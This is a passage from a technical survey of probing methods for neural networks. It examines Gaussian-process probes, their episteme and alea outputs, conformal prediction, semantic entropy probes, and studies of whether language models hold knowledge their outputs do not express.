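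In the last column, the judged probability is close to 0.5 when s is large, even though there are three positive labels for every negative one. GPP treats each positive label as another measurement of f_α at the same high value, and each negative label as another measurement of f_β at that value. When s is large, these measurements are precise enough to fix both functions near that value, whatever the proportion of positive labels. The difference between the functions is then close to 0, which gives a judged probability close to 0.5. With a true Beta distribution, the judged probability would approach 0.75 for every s, because it would depend on the counts of positive and negative labels, which keep growing in the ratio of three to one.

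As the number of labels grows, the variance of f also shrinks towards zero, so GPP's uncertainty falls even though its probability is wrong. It still ranks inputs correctly in this setting, because a higher share of positive labels gives a higher limit. With s = 5, the limit is 0.50 when half the labels are positive and 0.99 when all are. The error will differ when hidden states vary, as they do in real data, but a judged probability of 0.69 should not be read as an estimate that 69% of labels are positive.

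Lowering ε moves the prior towards clear labels and also raises episteme before there are any data. With ε = 0.001, episteme starts at 0.56, nearly as high as after two conflicting labels in the worked example. Episteme values are therefore comparable only between probes that use the same settings.

Milios and colleagues found that no single value of their version of ε was best for every dataset. They warn against choosing it by the marginal likelihood, the usual criterion for Gaussian processes, because this favours large values that bring the converted labels of the two classes closer together. They instead chose the value that gave the lowest classification loss on the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest inspecting the distributions after one or two labels and choosing settings that match the user's expectations.

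### Cost

Most of the computation goes into inverting two matrices, one for f_α and one for f_β, each with a row and a column for every labelled example. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams' book, gives the number of operations in the main step as n³/6 for n examples, which is about 170,000 per matrix for 100 examples and 170 billion for 10,000. Each new input then takes about n²/2 more operations per matrix.

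With the cosine kernel, GPP can avoid this problem on large datasets. Because f is a linear function of the extended hidden state, GPP can work with the distribution of the weights instead, which requires matrices with one row per weight. For Llama-3-8B, these matrices would have 4,097 rows regardless of the number of examples, so this method takes less computation once the probing set has more than 4,097 examples.

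## What the Gaussian-process experiments show and leave open

In their 2023 NeurIPS paper, Wang and colleagues tested GPP on image networks. In most tests, they trained the networks themselves and controlled the label noise, so they could compare GPP's three outputs with known answers.

### Three networks trained on 3D Shapes

Each picture in 3D Shapes shows one object against a floor and a wall. Six properties vary independently: the colours of the floor, wall and object (10 each), the object's size (8), its shape (4) and its orientation (15). Wang and colleagues grouped the colours into warm and cool and the sizes into small and large. They then trained three convolutional networks. The first learned 64 classes that combined shape, size and all three colours. The second learned only shape and size, and the third only the three colours.

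They then probed each network for colour and geometry (shape and size). GPP ranked new images about as well as ordinary linear probes and support vector machines, and about ten examples were enough for the colour properties. Its extra outputs therefore neither reduced nor improved its accuracy.

Geometry was hard to decode from the network that had learned only colour, but colour was easy to decode from the network that had learned only shape and size. Wang and colleagues call this obvious in hindsight, because colour is the only cue that separates the object from its background.

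That explanation is plausible but untested. Finding an object's outline requires detecting where the colour changes, not classifying the floor as warm or cool. The colour information may also be left over from the input, like the verb tense that Ravichander and colleagues decoded from networks whose task didn't require it. A probe on the same network with random weights would show how much of the colour information depends on training. Removing the colour directions and measuring the effect on shape recognition would test whether the network uses them.

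### Labels flipped at known rates

To test whether GPP detects fuzzy labels, Wang and colleagues took the network trained on all 64 classes and randomly changed some of the probe's positive colour labels to negative. Each positive image kept its label with a probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and negative labels stayed the same. A good probe should give positive images a judged probability close to their probability of keeping the label.

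The comparison method was an ensemble of 100 logistic regression probes. Each was trained on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the original set and equal to it in size, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The disagreement between the probes serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

GPP's judged probabilities correlated better with the true rates than the ensemble's did at every number of examples. When the true rate was 0.5, GPP's judged probabilities clustered around 0.5 as episteme rose. With eight or more examples, the ensemble gave about half of the positive images a probability above 0.8 and the other half one below 0.2. Its average was about right, but its individual predictions were confidently wrong. The ensemble also had higher episteme with two examples than with more.

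The extremes probably arise because logistic regression can fit even random labels when hidden states have many dimensions. Each probe then fits the flipped labels along with the correct ones. Bootstrap samples of the same data overlap heavily, so most of the 100 probes learn the same mistakes and agree with each other. A single logistic regression with a strong enough penalty on large weights might avoid this, but the fuzziness tests compare GPP only with the ensemble.

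Correlation is also lenient because it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low. If all positive examples share one hidden state, GPP's judged probabilities for the four rates approach 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.99 as labels accumulate. These values have a correlation of 0.99 with the true rates, although two of them are off by 0.06. Similarly, when only a quarter of the positive images kept their labels, GPP had an AUROC of almost 1 but an accuracy of about 50%. It ranked the positive images above the negative ones but gave nearly all the positive images a probability below 0.5.

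Wang and colleagues flipped labels only in the probe's training data. The network had learned from correct labels, and its hidden states were the same in all four conditions. The experiment therefore shows that GPP can detect noise in the labels a researcher supplies. Wang and colleagues describe alea as showing how fuzzy a concept is to the model, but the experiment doesn't show that GPP can detect a concept that the network itself represents vaguely.

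### Rabbits, dogs and olives

Two demonstrations use photographs. In the first, GPP estimates the probability that a photo of a rabbit belongs to an unnamed category, using hidden states from CoCa, a 2022 model trained on images and text. After one positive example, a photo of another rabbit, the estimate is 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowers it to 0.6. A second rabbit example raises the estimate if labeled positive and lowers it to 0.37 if labeled negative.

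The judged probabilities are sensible, but the account of episteme is less sensible. Wang and colleagues write that episteme increases as observations are added. By their definition, a judged probability of 0.96 requires an episteme of at least 2.2, because g can average 0.96 only if most of its distribution lies close to 1. With the settings from the 3D Shapes experiments, one positive and one negative label that give a probability of 0.6 can't produce an episteme above about 0.7. Episteme should therefore have dropped when the dog was added, as it did in the worked example. The variance of f falls with every label, so their description fits that variance better than it fits episteme.

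The second demonstration is about olives. In a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg, about 60% of people said that an olive is a fruit, so the label is fuzzy. For contrast, Wang and colleagues applied the nonsense word "blicket" to an olive in a martini glass. Whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket is uncertain for a different reason, which is that one example doesn't settle what the word means. GPP gave these results:

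| Is the olive a ... | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit? | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| blicket? | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPP is confident about the 57% and very uncertain about blickets. But they also say it is irrational for a probe to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 when episteme is low, and a probability of 91% with an episteme of 0.49 looks like an example of this.

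The blicket figures can't all be right under the published definition. Any distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.91 has an episteme of at least about 1.41, so 0.49 is too low. Averaging over several photos wouldn't help, because the same limit applies to the average. The other two numbers are easy to reproduce. With the 3D Shapes settings, one positive example whose cosine with the new hidden state is 0.71 gives a judged probability of 0.91 and an alea of 0.22, but an episteme of 1.58.

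The fruit row has a similar problem if it describes a single photo. For a distribution of the kind GPP produces, a judged probability of 0.57 and an alea of 0.63 imply an episteme between 0.4 and 0.5. An average over photos with different probabilities could explain the published episteme of 2.3. But if both rows describe single photos, the correct values would reverse the order in the table, and GPP's epistemic uncertainty would be lower for blickets than for fruit.

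The match between 57% and the human 60% may also be weak evidence about the network. If 60% of the labels at one hidden state are positive, GPP with these settings approaches a judged probability of 0.57, regardless of what the network has learned about olives.

### Detecting random noise

A probe should also have low confidence on inputs unlike its training examples. Wang and colleagues tested this using the variance of f on a mix of 1,024 images from 3D Shapes and 1,024 images of random noise. They also trained probes on ten pairs of animal categories from ImageNet, such as dogs and snakes, using hidden states from ResNet-50 and CoCa. They tested each probe on 128 photos of those animals and 128 noise images.

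GPP was about as good as the best competing method on each task, though not always the best. The competitors included the bootstrap ensemble, the distance to the nearest training example and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state lies from a class's average, allowing for the spread of the data. The Mahalanobis distance did worse with few examples. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because calculating it requires estimating the spread in every dimension, which isn't possible with fewer examples than dimensions.

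Random noise is an easy case because it looks nothing like a photo and probably produces unusual activations. A harder test for a probe trained on dogs and cats would be a wolf or a drawing of a dog. GPP would also miss unfamiliar inputs whose hidden states lie along the same line as the labelled ones, because the cosine kernel depends almost entirely on direction.

Even a harder test of this kind would show little about whether episteme measures what it should. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that success at detecting unfamiliar inputs also depends on how those inputs differ from the training data. A method can therefore succeed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

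### A sharp concept that looks fuzzy

None of these experiments used a property that the network stores nonlinearly. The exclusive-or problem, which no linear probe can solve, illustrates what would happen if one did. Suppose there are m labelled examples at each of four points, with positive labels at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative labels at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Recall that GPP treats a positive label as a high measurement of f_α and a negative label as a high measurement of f_β. The high measurements of f_α are at two opposite corners. Tilting f_α upwards towards (1, 1) would tilt it downwards towards (−1, −1), so the evidence for the two tilts cancels, and only the constant rises. The same happens to f_β at the other two corners, and its constant rises by the same amount. The mean of f is the difference between the two, which is zero for every possible hidden state. The judged probability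 is therefore exactly 0.5 everywhere, whatever the values of m, ε and s. (If the corners have unequal numbers of examples, the cancellation is only approximate.)

The variance of f keeps falling, however. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, its value at each corner is

1.60 × [1/(1 + 17.9m) + 1/(1 + 9.6m) + 1/(1 + 1.33m)]

This gives the following readings:

| Labels in total | Variance of f | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
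|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.014 | 0.50 | 2.09 | 0.69 |

With more data, GPP assigns higher confidence to the wrong conclusion that the two labels are equally likely. This conclusion follows from its assumptions, because GPP uses only linear functions and the best linear function for these data is flat.

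Othello-GPT may be a real example, since linear probes did poorly when discs were labelled black or white. GPP with its cosine kernel would probably assign high alea to many discs, although no disc is ambiguous.

Jiménez and colleagues describe the general problem. When a method can't represent the true function, or a penalty keeps it from doing so, its predictions have a systematic error, which the method treats as noise in the data. They trained an ensemble of networks on a curve that was steep and almost free of noise on one side. The ensemble failed to follow the curve there, overestimated the noise and reported low epistemic uncertainty.

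Checking the probabilities against the labels wouldn't reveal the mistake either. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for methods that return a distribution of probabilities. Among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the share of positive labels should equal the distribution's mean. In the exclusive-or example, all four corners receive the same distribution, with a mean of 0.5, and half the labels are positive, so GPP passes the test.

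### Telling the three causes apart

High alea can have at least three causes. The label may really vary, the hidden state may store the concept in a form the kernel can't detect, or the concept may be absent from the hidden state. The readings below are for 40 labels, half of them positive, with the same settings as before.

| Cause | Example | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
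| Fuzzy label | Half the labels at each of the four corners are positive | 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| Nonlinear storage | Exclusive-or | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Concept absent | All inputs have the same hidden state | 0.50 | 2.02 | 0.69 |

In practice, researchers can't identify the cause from differences in episteme, because episteme also depends on the number of labels, the settings and the arrangement of the hidden states. For instance, episteme reaches 2.09 on exclusive-or data with 400 labels.

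Labelling the same input several times would help identify the cause of high alea. If ten people label each picture independently and the label is a coin toss, all ten will agree on a given picture only 0.2% of the time. With three people, the chance is 25%, so a few labels for one picture prove little, but the amount of disagreement across many pictures is informative. If people consistently agree and alea is still high, the label is unambiguous, and the cause must lie in the hidden states or the probe.

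The next step is a second kernel. One option is the squared exponential kernel that Milios and colleagues used,

k(a, a′) = v × exp(−‖a − a′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how close two hidden states must be to count as similar. With ℓ = 1 and a single label at each corner of the exclusive-or example, the judged probability is 0.97 at the positive corners and 0.03 at the negative ones. If a nonlinear kernel gives confident and correct predictions on held-out inputs where the linear kernel reported a fuzzy label, the hidden states contained the information all along.

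If the second kernel fails too, the information is more likely to be absent, but another kernel might still find it, or the same one might with more examples. A network rarely destroys information about its input entirely, so "absent" often means only that no probe of reasonable complexity can find it.

A more flexible kernel also makes it harder to tell whether a result reflects the representation or what the probe itself has learned. With a small enough ℓ, GPP treats each tight cluster of hidden states as independent of the others and can learn any label for any cluster. If each word had its own cluster, GPP would learn the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task and predict them with high confidence and low alea on new sentences that contain the same words. To show that a low alea comes from the representation, a researcher would have to run such a control task with each kernel.

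A small ℓ causes the opposite problem away from the labelled examples. At a distance of 3ℓ, the similarity to a labelled hidden state is about 1% of its maximum, so the prediction stays close to the prior, with a judged probability near 0.5 and an episteme near 0.05. The same input can therefore look fuzzy with a linear kernel and unfamiliar with a narrow one.

Nonlinear kernels can be hard to fit as well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a different type of Gaussian-process probe on image encoders. They started with a Matérn kernel, another nonlinear kernel based on distance. The fits were unstable for several encoders, so they switched to a linear kernel.

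### Episteme and the model's knowledge

Wang and colleagues define episteme as the amount of knowledge the probe has about a label, so it can change without any change in the network's knowledge. In the rabbit demonstration, each new label given to the probe changes the evidence, but CoCa's weights and its hidden state for the photo stay the same.

The hidden states influence episteme because they determine how far a label for one input applies to another. But higher episteme doesn't mean a better representation. The network in the last row of the table above has the highest episteme of the three, even though it gives every input the same hidden state and so can't distinguish between them. Its episteme is high because each label applies fully to every other input, so a few labels are enough to establish that GPP can't do better than 50%.

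Comparing two networks by episteme would therefore be a mistake, even with the same labels and settings. For a single network, episteme or the variance of f can still show where the probe needs more examples. A judged probability of 0.5 with a high variance is a reason to label more inputs of that kind before concluding anything about the concept. Wang and colleagues planned to work on choosing examples this way but did not test it in the 2023 experiments.

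Like the output of any other probe, GPP's three outputs also do not show whether the network uses a feature. GPP's readings for colour at an earlier layer would be the same even if one of the later layers ignored colour completely. A researcher still needs an intervention to find out whether the network uses colour, and GPP's average weights are no safer as a steering direction than those of any other probe.

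### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a replication of GPP or a study that applies it to a language model. The original experiments covered only images, so nobody has shown how alea and episteme behave for properties such as truth or sentiment. Someone has adapted Google Research's GPax library for a project called assurance-uq, which suggests some interest in the method but isn't evidence of how well it works.

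A few studies combine similar mathematics with neural networks to improve training or make predictions more reliable, but none of them tests which concepts a network represents. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) uses a Gaussian process with a linear kernel to choose examples for fine-tuning a language model, and connects that kernel to the linear representation hypothesis. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits simple Bayesian models to a language model's hidden states, including a regression that predicts each layer from the previous one, and uses them to predict whether the language model's answer is correct. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to the errors of a frozen network that solves physics equations.

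In the closest later test, Lehmann and colleagues compared Gaussian-process probes with linear probes on 16 frozen encoders and four datasets of satellite and aerial images. They trained the Gaussian-process probes by variational inference, an approximate method, instead of converting labels into measurements as GPP does. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy. On clean images, the error was about 0.108 for the Gaussian-process probes and 0.036 for the linear probes. Adding heavy artificial clouds cut the linear probes' average accuracy from 84% to as little as 15%. On these clouded images, the Gaussian-process probes had similar accuracy to the linear probes and roughly half the calibration error.

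This could mean that the Gaussian-process probe became less confident on the cloudy images because they differed from its training images. But a probe that is less confident on all images could produce the same pattern, since its confidence would be too low for clean images but appropriate for cloudy ones, which it mostly gets wrong. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could lower the linear probe's confidence until its error on clean images also reached 0.108, then compare the two probes on the cloudy images.

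## Other uncertainty estimates, and whose uncertainty they measure

A probe's uncertainty differs from the uncertainty of the model it probes. A truth probe trained on ten statements about cities should be uncertain about a chemistry statement because it has seen no similar examples, even if the model answers chemistry questions perfectly. Conversely, a probe trained on 100,000 of the model's answers can predict with high confidence that the model is about to guess. GPP estimates the probe's uncertainty. Many studies of language models instead train a probe to predict whether the model is uncertain or wrong, and researchers call both uncertainty estimation.

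### Bayesian evidence

A distribution over probes can be used to score a whole representation as well as to make individual predictions. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, do this with the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a type of probe gives to the correct labels before any training. A type of probe here means a prior distribution over classifiers f, which could be a Gaussian process, as in GPP. With labels z and hidden states h, the evidence is

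p(z | h) = ∫ p(z | f) p(f | h) df

The evidence is low when a type of probe is too simple for any of its classifiers to fit the labels, and also when it is so flexible that its prior spreads probability over many other labellings. Immer and colleagues score a representation by the highest evidence that any type of probe in a large set achieves on it, so they don't have to choose between linear and nonlinear probes in advance.

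They mention a close connection to description length. The chain rule of probability shows what it is:

p(z₁, …, z_N | h) = p(z₁ | h) × p(z₂ | z₁, h) × … × p(z_N | z₁, …, z_{N−1}, h)

Each factor is the probability of the next label after the probe has learned from the earlier ones. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the product into a sum of the bits needed to send each label in turn. The −log₂ of the evidence is therefore exactly the length of an online code that retrains after every label and averages over all plausible probes. Voita and Titov's code approximates this by retraining only after each block of labels and using a single trained probe.

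For example, suppose four statements share one hidden state. Probe type A always gives a positive label a probability of 0.5. Type B starts with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely and updates on each label. If all four labels are positive, B's predictions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Their product, B's evidence, is 1/5, which gives a code length of 2.3 bits, compared with 4 bits for A. If the last label is negative, B's final factor is 1/5 instead of 4/5 and its code length rises to 4.3 bits, so the simpler type A has the shorter code.

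Immer and colleagues tested the method on 28 language tasks. Random representations never scored higher than pretrained ones. A linear probe was enough for the random representations, while BERT sometimes did better with a nonlinear probe. On some grammatical tasks, fastText's static word vectors scored higher than BERT.

They explain the first result by saying that random representations encode no linguistic property. That can't be right for untrained networks, since Zhang and Bowman's probes tagged most words correctly from an untrained network's representations. A better explanation is that the evidence includes predictions made after only a few examples, when probes on untrained networks do badly. For neural probes, researchers must also approximate the integral, so the scores are not exact code lengths.

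### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a probe's output into a set of possible labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to give each output a prediction set with a statistical coverage guarantee. If the researcher chooses 90% coverage, the set will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time.

In the simplest version, the researcher sets aside some labelled examples that the probe has not trained on, say 99. Each example's error score is 1 minus the probability that the probe gives to its correct label. For 90% coverage, the researcher takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold, q. The prediction set for a new input contains every label to which the probe gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

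The guarantee assumes that the new example and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new example's error score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The guarantee no longer holds when a probe is calibrated on statements about cities and used on statements about chemistry, because those examples are not exchangeable.

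In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) use conformal prediction in a truth probe called sAwMIL, which classifies statements as true, false or neither. Each statement has one hidden state per token but only one label, so the method must also learn which tokens carry the relevant signal. It trains three linear probes, each separating one class from the other two, then rescales their scores and converts them into three probabilities with a softmax.

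An answer of "neither" differs from uncertainty about the answer. With q = 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. Probabilities of 0.05 for true, 0.10 for false and 0.85 for neither give the set {neither}, which is a definite answer. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 give {true, false}, which shows uncertainty between the two. An ordinary truth probe has only two classes and might return 0.5 in both cases.

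The guarantee is for average coverage over all statements, which can be 90% even if coverage is 98% on three quarters of them and 66% on the rest. A useless probe can also satisfy the guarantee by returning large sets. In the exclusive-or problem, a linear probe gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so every set contains both and coverage is 100%. Like a high alea, such a set does not show whether the label is fuzzy or the probe is too simple.

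### Gaussian processes inside the network

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, apply Gaussian processes to activations without training a probe for any property. Their method, GAPA, replaces a network's activation function φ with a Gaussian process whose prior mean is φ itself. One example of φ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They run the training data through the network once, save the inputs to φ, and condition the Gaussian process on the value of φ at each saved input.

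These measurements equal the prior mean exactly, so conditioning never changes the mean, and the network makes the same predictions as before. But conditioning does reduce the variance near the saved inputs, so an input unlike the training data gets a higher variance. To save computation, GAPA summarises the saved inputs by cluster centres and uses only the 50 nearest for each prediction. Using fewer points can't lower the variance of a Gaussian process, so using only 50 centres never makes the network look more certain than using all of them would.

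GAPA then passes the variance through the remaining layers. For a weighted sum, it treats the activations as independent and adds their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. If z = 2h₁ − h₂ and the two activations have variances of 0.1 and 0.4, then z has a variance of 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. An ordinary activation function multiplies the variance by the square of its slope at the mean input. A ReLU unit with a mean input slightly below zero has a slope of zero there, so it passes on no variance, even if the input could easily have been positive.

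Bergna and colleagues report that GAPA matches or beats strong competing methods at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs, in tasks that include language modelling. GAPA's variance measures how far an input is from the training data, weighted by how much the affected activations matter to the output. They call this epistemic uncertainty, although the value of ReLU is known exactly at every input. The variance can't show that a network has learned something false about familiar inputs.

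### Predicting semantic entropy

A language model's own uncertainty shows in how much its answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly. The wording can vary when the meaning does not, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, a measure by Farquhar and colleagues, therefore groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a second model judges that each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

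H = −Σ p_k log p_k

If the model answers "Paris" all ten times, the entropy is 0. If it answers "Paris" six times, "Rome" three times and "Naples" once, the entropy is 0.90 nats.

Sampling the answers typically takes 5 to 10 times as much compute per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead trained a linear probe to predict the entropy from one hidden state. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from a single answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low at the threshold that left the least variation within the two groups, and trained logistic regression to predict the group. They tried hidden states from the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything, and from the end of the answer.

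This procedure does not require knowing the correct answers. Kossen and colleagues expected entropy to be easier to extract than correctness, because entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts about the world. On new tasks, their probes detected hallucinations better than probes trained on correctness, but less well than the sampling methods, which require more computation.

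A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question has a semantic entropy of 0, so even a probe that predicted entropy perfectly would miss the error. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe two types of hallucination. The first type has hidden states that largely overlap with those of factual answers, which makes standard detectors ineffective. The second forms separate clusters and is easy to detect. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true.

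*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on stand-ins for entropy failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It used pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, taken from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Uncertainty about a question can't show which of two answers is right, so this result doesn't contradict Kossen and colleagues, whose probes had to identify the questions a model is likely to get wrong.

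### The Bayesian Linear Lens

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* predicts correctness directly, with a method called the Bayesian Linear Lens. The method describes how each activation changes from one layer to the next when the model is right, and how it changes when the model is wrong. For each activation, it fits two Bayesian linear regressions that predict the change from the previous layer, one on questions that the model answered correctly and one on questions that it got wrong. It then compares how well they predict the change y on a new question:

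log [ p(y | previous layer, correct) / p(y | previous layer, incorrect) ]

Suppose an activation rises by 1.0. The "correct" regression predicted a rise of 0.8 and the "incorrect" one predicted 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log ratio is (0.8² − 0.2²) / (2 × 0.5²) = 1.2, so the change is about 3.3 times as likely under the "correct" regression. A final regression selects a small number of these features and combines them into one confidence score.

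The study tested this on four models with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after fitting the regressions on about 100,000 other questions. The table compares AUROCs for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Output confidence is the model's probability for its chosen answer, and the lens scores also use it.

| Model | Output confidence | Probe on raw activations | Bayesian Linear Lens |
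|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

The lens greatly improves on output confidence for Qwen3-8B, but a plain probe on the same activations does just as well. The two differ by less than 0.001 in all four models, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the Bayesian step added almost nothing. With 100,000 training examples, there was probably little uncertainty left about the regression weights, which is the kind of uncertainty a Bayesian method handles better.

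For open questions from TriviaQA, the researchers replaced the regressions with a sparse probe trained on activations recorded while the model answered and then judged its own answer. The probe's AUROCs were between 0.87 and 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy computed from samples. On a familiar kind of question, a probe trained on correctness can thus beat semantic entropy, the measure that Kossen and colleagues' probes approximate.

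### What makes a correctness probe transfer

Studies of such probes often differ in features, training data and labels at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a good result. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these choices separately in *From Signals to Transfer*. They compared 19 kinds of features on seven question-answering datasets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

When training and test questions came from the same dataset, linear probes on raw hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to reach most of the achievable performance. More complex probes helped mainly with weak features and generally did worse on new datasets.

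All the probes lost accuracy on new datasets, especially when the format changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Probes trained on raw hidden states lost much of their advantage. Those trained on compressed features, such as the ten highest output probabilities or measures of how much activations vary inside the model, lost less, probably because raw hidden states also contain information about the question's topic and format, which a probe can exploit only while they stay the same.

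Probes worked better when a language model had labelled the training answers as correct or incorrect than when the labels came from word matching. Asking the probed model for a one-sentence explanation before its answer generally made the probes worse, even though its answers were no less accurate.

Srey and colleagues then applied probes trained on these benchmarks to individual claims in long texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. On average, the best probes did about as well as methods that need no training, including ones that sample five answers. But results varied widely, and for some combinations of feature and subject the probes performed close to chance.

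Strong models answer most available training questions correctly, which leaves a probe few errors to learn from. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) addressed this by damaging a copy of the model. They either switched off random parts of its attention layers or trained it to do worse on easy science questions. They then trained a probe on the damaged copy's hidden states and used it on the original model. Its probabilities were notably better calibrated on hard questions than those of a probe trained on the undamaged model, and only slightly worse calibrated on easy ones. Because the probe learned from the damaged copy's errors, the method works only to the extent that the two models' hidden states are similar when the models are uncertain.

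### Reading the model or the question

A correctness probe can do well by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about what this particular model knows. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted whether the answer would be right, although probes trained on trivia did poorly on mathematical reasoning. The probes could have been detecting what the model knew or only how hard the question was, since a question's difficulty is often visible in its text.

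One way to separate the explanations is to probe a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its own hidden states and from those of other models that had read the same question. On standard tests, the model's own hidden states gave no advantage. They suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any private knowledge. Srey and colleagues also found that a second model's hidden states could help judge the first model's claims. This is useful when the first model's activations are secret, but it means such a probe may not be measuring the first model's uncertainty.

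The baseline can also include features of the question. In one test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, adding hidden states to the model's output probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included six features of the question, the gain fell to about 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero with the available data.

The study also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and the baseline did so in 52%. However, in 78% of a larger set of pairs, the model took longer to state its result in the right answer than in the wrong one. The probe could have been detecting how far the model had got rather than whether it was correct.

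### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Some researchers conclude from probes that language models have more knowledge than their outputs express. In one sense this is almost guaranteed, because a model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states, so the hidden states must contain at least as much information. A substantive claim has to specify how the knowledge can be extracted and how the output may be used in the comparison.

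*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge by comparing methods of scoring answers. For each question, a method's score is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which it ranks the correct answer higher. External methods may use only the model's output probabilities, while internal ones may also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method scores clearly higher than every external one. For example, a question with two correct and five incorrect answers has ten pairs. If the external score is 5/10 and the internal score is 7/10, the relative gap is 40%. This figure doesn't show that the external method did no better than random ranking, which would also get 5/10 on average.

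The study tested about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each from three models. The internal method was a linear probe on the hidden states of each question and answer. It beat three external methods: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

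For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had taken these answers from a database and added them to the candidates. Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's usual answer.

Because the comparison is within each question, the probe can't succeed by recognising hard questions, which makes this stronger evidence than most correctness probes provide. The comparison also doesn't depend on a cut-off. But the probe was trained on labelled answers to similar questions, while the external methods weren't trained at all. The definition requires the internal method to beat every possible external one, including a classifier trained on the output probabilities. It doesn't require the model to use the information, so the probe shows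 only that the knowledge can be extracted.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had already examined this difference in training. They compared probes with the direct answers of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Dataset | Direct answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
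| SciQ, science questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. If half the claims are true, and a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for true claims and 0.8 for false ones, it always answers "true" and is right half the time. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 would make it right every time without drawing on any hidden knowledge. Something similar may have happened on CREAK, where the direct answers were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could have changed the result substantially.

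They also sorted the disagreements by confidence. Following earlier work that had compared such disagreements to deception, they used that word for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. These cases were common only on CREAK. Elsewhere, the model was usually confident while the probe was unsure, or each method did better on different questions. The gain from averaging on SciQ supports the second explanation, because the direct answers must have contained information the probe missed.

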